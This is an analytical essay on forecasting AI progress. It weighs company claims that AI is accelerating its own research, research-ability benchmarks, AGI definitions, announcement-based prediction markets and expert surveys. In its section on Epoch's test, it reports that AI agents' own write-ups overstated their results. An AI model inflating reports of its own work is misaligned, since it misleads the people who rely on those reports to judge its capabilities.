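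One news article made OpenAI's evidence of its agents' abilities sound stronger than it was. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but OpenAI's figure was for the agents' running time. The article said the four-to-eight-hour tasks had taken the agents that long, when OpenAI had estimated how long they would take a person. It also reported that several teams had stopped holding help sessions for researchers because agents now did the job, whereas OpenAI had said that attendance was falling at several teams' sessions and that one team had stopped holding them.

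A forecaster who believed the first of these figures might reason that each day of human work now produces 4.1 days of research, and cut a 24-month wait to under six months. OpenAI itself warned against that conclusion. It expects overall progress to be slower than the figures suggest, because the supply of computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit research.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the announcement should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that OpenAI has a strict version of the intern, one that completes most tasks of a few days without help. If OpenAI has it, the company would announce success with probability 0.95. If it has only a weaker version, the probability is still 0.7, because OpenAI's wording allows the claim. The announcement then raises the forecast from 30% to 37%. Suppose also that the finding that people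 often had to step in on tasks of a day or less has a probability of 0.1 if the strict version exists and 0.7 if it doesn't. Including that finding lowers the forecast from 37% to 8%. The finding changes the forecast much more than the announcement does, but it averages over six months in which agents were improving, so it may already have been out of date in September.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards a full automated researcher by March 2028. In the livestream, Pachocki described this as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own. The Decoder describes a system of many agents that tackles complex problems across several sciences. Kahn describes one that sets its own research questions and needs less human input. These are already three different events, and forecasters have more than a year to choose one and decide what would count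 as achieving it. The developer Simon Willison (2026) joked about how often OpenAI now talks about RSI, calling it the company's "new AGI", and noted that OpenAI never spells out the abbreviation in the announcement.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

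Both statements can be true. AI research may be getting harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. If the pace would have fallen to 80% of its old level without AI, and AI makes researchers 1.25 times as fast, the two effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The index then rises as steadily as before, even though a fifth of the progress depends on AI, which an executive could reasonably call a major factor.

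A recent speed-up would also be hard to detect. If DeepMind had been progressing 1.2 times as fast for four months, its index would be ahead of the old trend by less than one month of normal progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant very little by "self-improvement". If he meant only that AI helps build its successors, any lab whose engineers use AI to write code is already doing it.

The statements are less consistent about Gemini 4 Argon, which brought Google closer to the leading models than it had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Argon scored above the trend on DeepMind's index, and in October the lab attributed this to more computing power and more investment in its organisation. If Kavukcuoglu was including Argon in the recent gains, he gave AI much more credit than the lab had a few weeks earlier. This is a difference in emphasis rather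 than a flat contradiction, because "a major factor" leaves room for other factors.

The October report deserves more weight than the November remark because it rests on an index and a count of code changes. Its modesty alone doesn't make it more trustworthy. Company safety frameworks treat AI that speeds up AI research as a danger level, so a lab has a reason to report that it hasn't reached that level, and an executive promoting new models has a reason to sound excited. For DeepMind up to October, a forecaster could reasonably use a speed-up factor close to 1. The November remark is better evidence against the forecast that progress will soon slow down because good ideas are running out, since AI may be helping the lab keep up its old pace.

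AI already wrote more than half of DeepMind's code, but people were still involved in 88% of changes. A sharp fall in that 88% figure would be better evidence of automated research than another rise in the share of AI-written code. The figure is also relevant to Amodei's newer prediction, because AI that handles software engineering from start to finish would not need a person to steer most changes.

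### Testing research ability directly

Researchers outside the large companies have begun to test whether AI can do the parts of research that come before and after the coding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method. Epoch chose a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked AI agents to invent something as good and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

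The agents' own write-ups overstated the results, which matters to anyone who relies on AI-written reports to judge how much research AI is doing. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method. Both already had information about that method, so their results are weak evidence about AI's ability to invent methods.

The test is demanding, and failure is hard to interpret, because Epoch compared the agents with one published success. The researchers who developed that method had presumably had other ideas that failed, and most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have matched it either. A model that passed would have shown remarkable ability, but the test cannot settle whether one that failed is as good as an ordinary researcher. It does justify doubt about any claim that the models it tested could run a research programme alone.

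*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used a different standard. It gave agents two unpublished research questions and had the original authors judge the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both results. This is again a very small sample, but the judges were looking for good research, which an automatic score cannot easily capture.

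*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a much more impressive result on a narrower skill. It tested *research taste*, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it supplied the problems, so it measured only the last two. On eight tasks typical of leading AI research, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

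Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. It reached the experts' score with about 43% as much experimental computing, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The confidence interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight or very large. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The trend depends heavily on which result a forecaster extrapolates. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, which would multiply it by 16 in a year. But the models' final scores had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent change, a pace that would multiply them by less than 1.8 in a year. Both results can hold if later improvements on a task take much more computing than early ones, because a slightly better score can then correspond to a large saving in computing. The claim that "AI research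 taste is doubling every three months" would therefore be a fair description of efficiency but would badly mislead forecasters about final scores.

Efficient experiments matter to forecasters because computing power may limit research once AI has taken over the coding. *TastyBench*, which introduces another test of research taste, quotes the argument in "AI 2027" that without better choices of experiment, research would run into sharply diminishing returns.

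The earlier calculation shows how much the 2.3 figure could speed up research. It assumes that coding takes 30% of a project's time, waiting for experiments takes 50%, and everything else, including choosing the problem, takes 20%. These shares are invented, and the calculation also assumes that the result carries over to real projects. If AI removes 90% of the coding time, coding falls to 3% of the original total. If it also makes experiments 2.3 times as efficient, waiting for them falls from 50% to about 22%. With the other 20% unchanged, the project takes about 45% of its original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. The confidence interval gives a speedup of between 1.5 and 2.9 times. At 2.2 times the speed, a capability 24 months away would arrive in about 11 months.

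That is a large change, and it doesn't require an AI that can work as a researcher on its own. A forecaster who dismisses every claim of automated research because the agents failed Epoch's test could therefore miss a real speed-up. But even if coding and experiments took no time, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to fivefold. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over much of the rest, including choosing the problem.

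Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project within Anthropic's fellowship programme, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Because the score measures agreement with the researchers, a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose marks. Testing whether this is happening would require carrying out the proposals on which the model and the researchers disagreed.

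## AGI by announcement: company definitions and the markets that rely on them

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about a new model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". A year earlier, a formal claim of that kind could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft, because their contract depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. People also bet on such claims through Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets that pay out when a company announces AGI. Some readers take the market prices as the probability that AGI will exist.

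### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That could mean all kinds of work, including nursing and roofing, which would require very good robots, or only work done at a computer. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that the field has drifted towards the second reading. AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making a cup of coffee, but most researchers dropped the physical tasks as robotics fell behind. OpenAI also uses a shorter definition that does not mention work: systems that are "generally smarter than humans", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

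Well-informed people disagree about whether existing models already meet the charter's definition. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, partly because the model could not manage a vending machine at a profit.

Cotra thinks the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down" and proposes another milestone, a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would need its own power supply, chip factories and repair robots. Cotra thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, so we learn little about what else someone expects from knowing that they think AGI has arrived.

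### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 in return for a licence to its technology and a share of its revenue. OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, left OpenAI's board to determine when the company had attained AGI and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable product by deciding that a vague phrase applied to it. Later agreements changed both the criteria for AGI and who decides whether they have been met.

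| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original structure | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | OpenAI would keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but risk a fight with a major investor |
| 2023 agreement, as the press reported it | Systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits | Microsoft reportedly had to agree | Microsoft would lose access to later technology, so it gained by refusing |
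| October 2025 | A definition in the contract | OpenAI declared AGI, then an expert panel had to verify it | OpenAI's revenue payments would end, and Microsoft would lose its rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | None | OpenAI can say what it likes | No payment depends on it, so mainly publicity |

Willison's collection of the companies' statements about the clause includes the report of the $100 billion test. The test names an exact figure, but because it uses the words "can generate", whether a system meets it depends on a forecast of future sales. It also measures commercial success rather than ability. A modest chatbot with a huge advertising business might pass, while a system that outperformed every scientist would fail if competitors offered the same thing at cost.

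OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel on 28 October 2025 as part of a larger deal with Microsoft. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to become a more conventional company, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that it would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished converting by the end of the year. Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. It also received a 27% stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft therefore had mixed incentives, because a verified declaration of AGI would end some of its rights but might also raise the value of its stake.

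The panel improved on letting OpenAI's board judge alone, though the announcement did not name its members or describe a test. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they dropped the clause two months later. OpenAI now makes capped payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032.

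### What company leaders have claimed

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", and immediately afterwards predicted that agents might "join the workforce".

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to build a billion-dollar company, suggesting five, ten or twenty years. Huang replied, "I think it's now," and added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," as TechSpot reports. By this definition, an AI that built a company briefly worth a billion dollars would count as AGI. The headline of Kahn (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, gives the claim without the definition, though it adds that nobody can agree on what AGI means.

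Brockman's remarks in September were more careful than his closing line. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. Constantin quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

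Some news coverage turned this into a company declaration. RIA Novosti's *OpenAI объявила о начале эры общего искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said Astra reached the level of AGI. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) also attributed the "AGI era" to the company. A few days earlier, Altman had reportedly said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". The quotation comes from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on what looks like an automated blog, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, OpenAI's two most senior leaders gave the public opposite impressions within a week.

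Three days after the briefing, Huang posted that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier post, which he deleted, gave the number as 300,000. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, though Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day.

No major AI company appears to have formally declared AGI by early December 2026. Brockman came closest. His remark is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders were impressed with Astra, but weak evidence that Astra meets the charter's definition, since he was promoting the model and offered no test. Epoch AI's employee test, which every model failed in November, bears more directly on that question.

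### Markets that pay on an announcement

A share in a prediction market pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 13 cents implies a probability of about 13%. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) opened on the day OpenAI announced the expert panel. Kalshi has two similar markets, which the digital wallet Solflare also offers as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?* All prices below predate Astra's launch. The lower Polymarket price comes from a page titled *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* on ClearMarket, a site that compares the rules of prediction markets.

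| Market | What has to happen | Sources for the verdict | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI by 31 December 2026 | Mainly official information from OpenAI or its representative, but also "a consensus of credible reporting" | 14% in mid-May, 12% in early June |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline | OpenAI | Around April: 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
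| Kalshi, any company | A company "officially announces that it has achieved" AGI by the deadline, after the market opens | The company, US regulatory filings or any of 19 news outlets | June: 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |

Kalshi's market on whether any company will announce AGI has the most detailed rule. The announcement must explicitly state that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not count. A private company qualifies only if at least two major business news outlets have covered it.

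The titles of both Kalshi markets refer to when somebody will "achieve" AGI, but their rules depend on when somebody announces it. In February 2026, PredictStreet (2026) reported that Kalshi's traders saw a 42% probability that OpenAI "will achieve AGI before the year 2030", although the traders had priced an announcement. In late 2025, The Information correctly described the markets as giving an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement the following year, but it also suggested that such bets might offer clues about when AGI will arrive.

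In the same article, The Information reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds on AGI arriving before or after 2036. By June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030. The comparison is rough because the traders, dates and rules all differ, but it fits the idea that people expect a company to announce AGI well before it arrives.

Polymarket's market on the question is also small enough that a few people can move the price. Traders had exchanged $68,632 by mid-May, whereas bets on a single OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in one week the previous autumn.

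### What a 13% price can mean

Polymarket's price was about 13% around the start of June 2026. Let p be the probability that OpenAI builds AGI by the deadline, a the probability that it announces AGI if it has built AGI, and f the probability that it announces AGI if it hasn't. The price should then equal p × a + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose a contract pays out if OpenAI announces AGI. One trader thinks that there is a 26% chance of AGI, that OpenAI would announce it half the time, and that it would never make a false announcement. For this trader, the contract's fair price is 0.26 × 0.5 = 13%. Another trader thinks the chance of AGI is only 5%. This trader also expects OpenAI to announce real AGI half the time, but sees an 11% chance of a false announcement if there is no AGI. For this trader, the fair price is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.11, which also rounds to 13%.

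The two traders could agree on the price for months while one thinks AGI is five times as likely as the other does. The price alone doesn't limit how much traders can disagree about AGI. Someone who is certain that AGI will never exist but sees a 13% chance of a false claim would accept the same price as someone who is sure OpenAI will build it but sees a 13% chance that the company will admit it.

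They would also learn different things from the result. If OpenAI announced AGI, the first trader would be certain that it existed, while the second would raise the probability from 5% to only 19%. If the year ended without an announcement, the first trader should still see a 15% chance that OpenAI had AGI without announcing it.

Changes in law or contracts can change a and f even when the technology stays the same. Suppose that before April 2026 a trader put p at 10%, a at 50% and f at 10%, for a price of 14%. Dropping the Microsoft clause removed a financial reason to claim AGI early. If that halved f, the price should have fallen to 9.5%. But it also removed Microsoft's reason to dispute such a claim, which made vague claims less risky. If that raised f to 15%, the price should have risen to 18.5%. When a reporter pressed Brockman on the term at the briefing, he mentioned the missing contractual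 trigger, which gives some support to the second possibility.

In May, a summary on Polymarket's page listed the independent panel as a "high bar" for an announcement, and the same paragraph mentioned that the new Microsoft deal had removed the AGI clauses. Even under the old contract, the panel would not have mattered much to the bet, because it would have verified a declaration after OpenAI made it, and the market's rule required only the declaration.

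### Are the rules cheap and clear?

People usually defend announcement rules by saying that anyone can apply them quickly and cheaply. Somebody can check OpenAI's website for an announcement of AGI, whereas a market on whether OpenAI has built AGI would have to choose a definition and pay people to apply it. On Polymarket, an approved user proposes an answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it, and holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputes.

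The rules have worked well when companies kept quiet, as in two markets where nobody had to define AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved to No on 8 August 2025, a day after the model's release. About a thousand traders bet on Polymarket's version of the question for 2025, and by the end a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent, according to trading records on Struct.

Brockman's briefing is harder to classify. He is plainly an "official representative" of OpenAI, and "I think we're there" comes close to announcing AGI. But he presented it as a personal belief, left others to judge and avoided the question about a formal declaration. Polymarket's rule also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting", and the reports differed. ClearMarket had already classed the rule as having multiple sources and no tie-break. The strict reading, that this was not an announcement, seems better,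 but a trader holding Yes shares could reasonably argue otherwise. Kalshi's longer rule works better here, because "AGI era" is not one of its accepted phrases and Brockman did not state outright that the company had achieved AGI.

In March, Huang said, "We've achieved AGI." He runs a public company and used an accepted verb, but it is unclear whether "we" meant Nvidia or the whole industry. Kalshi's market on whether any company would announce AGI was still trading in June, so the remark had not settled it. Huang's September post more clearly falls outside the rule, because he credited OpenAI's model and the rule requires a company to announce its own achievement.

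Traders can also object to a payout that follows the rules exactly. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* would have counted a decision to exclude a model from Microsoft's licence as a yes. One trader complained that executives might do this only "to get out of a contract", and thought that should clearly not count. The person who wrote the question had since deleted their account, so nobody could ask what they had meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that such disputes are common enough for bettors to have a rude name for someone who foresees an event but loses on a technicality.

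A tighter list of phrases can prevent some of these arguments, but it doesn't bring the market price closer to the probability of AGI. Including more companies may move the price further away. If twenty companies each had an independent 3% chance of falsely announcing AGI before 2031, the chance of at least one false announcement would be 46%. These numbers are invented, but a struggling company could gain a lot of attention by making such a claim in a single sentence.

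Company insiders can also know about an announcement in advance, or even write it. Kalshi bars anyone with important non-public information from trading on the any-company market, and The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they know. Insider trading might make the price a better forecast of the announcement, but not of AGI itself unless the decision to announce depended on what the model could do.

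The defence is strongest for someone who needs to predict the announcement itself, as a Microsoft investor had good reason to do before April 2026. Someone assessing the risk from very capable AI needs p, and has to estimate a and f separately before the price is useful. Kalshi could at least prevent the simplest misreading by replacing "achieve" in its titles with "announce", which Polymarket's title already uses.

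## AGI by written criteria: Metaculus, expert panels and surveys

Markets on company announcements leave the definition of AGI to the companies. Other forecasters have tried to define it themselves, either by listing tests a machine must pass or by describing the work it must be able to do. Their definitions are much clearer than "AGI", but the median dates forecast under them range from 2027 to 2116.

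### Two lists of tests

Metaculus runs two long-standing questions on when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) lists four harder tests that at least some people could pass. Each question requires a single system to pass all four of its tests.

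| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average |
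| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot |

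In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers interpret by common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."

By February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weak tests as passed, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. These are three different systems, but newer models can presumably do everything the older ones did.

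Whether AI has passed the Turing test is more doubtful. In one study, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but a commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* points out that the conversations lasted only five minutes. Metaculus's administrators interpret the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Such a judge could identify most commercial chatbots by asking for something their makers have trained them to refuse. Developers would probably have to build a model specifically to deceive people for it to pass.

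The SAT test also requires that the model's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Leading models easily reach the required score, but a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten. A strict resolver could therefore fail every leading model on school mathematics, even though the same models have solved almost all of FrontierMath.

Montezuma's Revenge may remain unsolved under these rules partly because no company has much to gain from solving it. A developer could also meet the requirement by training an existing model on the game, without making the model much more general. A cruder workaround would be to present four separate programs as one system. To discourage this, the rules require that the system can discuss its own performance, for example by explaining an SAT answer or reporting its progress in the game.

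The model car is probably the biggest obstacle on the harder list. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, while the median for general AI was 2033. 175 people had answered the Turing test question and about 1,800 had answered the general AI question, so the four-year gap is only a rough guide to how many years the remaining tests add.

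Even under these rules, a company's own statement can settle the question. Manifold reproduces the three ways to settle the general AI question: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The developers' statement would still be much better evidence than "we have achieved AGI", because the company would have to claim four specific abilities and others could ask it to demonstrate them.

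### The prize that stopped

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots, and no entrant ever won its silver medal. The organisers last held it in 2019, in a very different format, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years later. Five people answered, and their median forecast was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, 33 days after it opened, presumably because the contest no longer existed.

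The question relied on an outside body to keep running the same contest for ten years or more, and that body had already stopped. The question had looked exact because the answer depended only on whether the organisers awarded a medal, so nobody would need to argue about what intelligence means.

The weakly general AI question remained usable because its wording is looser. It requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so an equivalent test can count, but somebody has to decide what is equivalent. Before the GPT-4.5 study, 791 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, with a median probability of 60%. They were forecasting both what AI would do and how strictly Metaculus would judge it.

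### How the dates have moved

The table gives the median dates on the two Metaculus questions at different times. A dash means there is no figure for that month.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
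| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The latest median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030, only eleven days later than in February 2025. In between, forecasters moved the median more than three years later and then brought it forward again. Longterm Wiki recorded a median of September 2032 in March 2026, so most of the return happened within nine months.

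Forecasts on the weak question have followed a different pattern. In December 2024 the median date on Metaculus was two years away. By July 2025 it had slipped to May 2027, and it has stayed in 2027 since. On 26 October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, about ten months away. Forecasters also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some may have thought that an existing system qualified and that Metaculus would eventually backdate its verdict. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

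On that October day, the two medians were three years and two months apart, although mostly the same people were probably answering both questions. The titles differ only by the word "weakly", so someone who reports that "Metaculus expects AGI in 2027" may not know that they have chosen the question with the easier list of criteria.

### LEAP's definition and its jury

Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about a much broader test. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

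Unlike OpenAI's charter, this definition specifies the work, the humans to compare against, the share of each job and the price. It is also demanding, because a system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not meet it if the system fell short in one small profession.

Testing an AI against professionals in every occupation would be impractical, so LEAP counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its own panellists agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

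News reports could easily drop the words "assuming that it does", which make a large difference. An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if so, makes 40% by 2050. By 2065 the figure is 60%. On a straight line between the two, the experts reach even odds in about 2057. (The medians come from separate answers, so this is only approximate.)

A panel has no product to sell, which makes it a better judge than the company that built the system. But panellists in 2050 will have to interpret the definition without having tested every occupation, and many of today's members will have left, so the forecasts depend partly on how future panellists will read it. Definitions also change easily. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person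 is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority of tasks" could leave out some occupations altogether.

### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to two questions that seem to describe the same machines.

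*High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both survey questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

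The researchers' answers put it 69 years later.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it was not limited to one year. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes it.

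The two questions differed in more than their definitions. The HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the full automation question did not. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest jobs to automate, they may well have given a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignored the instruction about adoption.

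A second experiment in the same survey tested the effect of phrasing alone. It gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for dates, such as the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked for probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The survey weighted the two phrasings equally for both HLMI and full automation, so phrasing can't explain the 69-year gap between those two forecasts.

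The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers may widen the gap. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, counting "never" as a hundred million years, and averaged the curves. If three in ten respondents effectively say "never", the average reaches 50% only when the other seven give a mean probability of 71%, which could take decades longer. A few more sceptics would therefore delay the 50% date by much more than the 10% date. This fits the survey, where the 10% dates for the two questions were only ten years apart.

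To measure the effect of the definition alone, a survey would have to give both questions the same introduction and lead-in, or vary these separately. Until one does, we can't tell how much of the 69-year difference comes from the definition and how much from the introduction and lead-in.

### The scenario called "slow"

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. It can also book a week's family holiday and make songs as good as a record label's. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, with occasional help.

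Critics objected that the slow scenario already described very capable AI, and that the survey offered no option for anything less. One critic, commenting on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that the scenario was more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters, who expected comparable household robots only in mid-2032. If so, the survey may make the panel look more bullish than it would have if LEAP had asked its members for dates.

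One of LEAP's researchers replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* the future, so "slow" also covered every slower future. The survey also told them that AI might advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others. The researcher agreed that the published results should have mentioned "best matching", and noted that some people had the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already arrived.

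The reply answers the complaint that pessimists had nothing to choose, but the label "slow" may still have made such progress seem like the least one could expect. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had seen examples of unlikely events. LEAP's researcher objected, reasonably, that this shows a problem with eliciting tiny probabilities, not with describing scenarios.

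The critics had a stronger case in 2025 than they do now. GPT-6 Astra's reported success on week-long tasks makes the programming part of the slow scenario look modest, though METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs and don't test the part about dishwashers.

Titotal's post concerned a different error. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that a majority will vote "rapid". The institute corrected the wording in December 2025. LEAP's 2026 question on AGI avoids this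 problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

### How much the definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND review that differing definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They write that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The surveys allow a rough check, because the definition changes in some comparisons and stays nearly fixed in others.

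| What differs | What stays the same | Gap between 50% dates |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general or general AI | Platform and day | 3 years |
| HLMI or full automation, with different lead-ins | Survey | 69 years |
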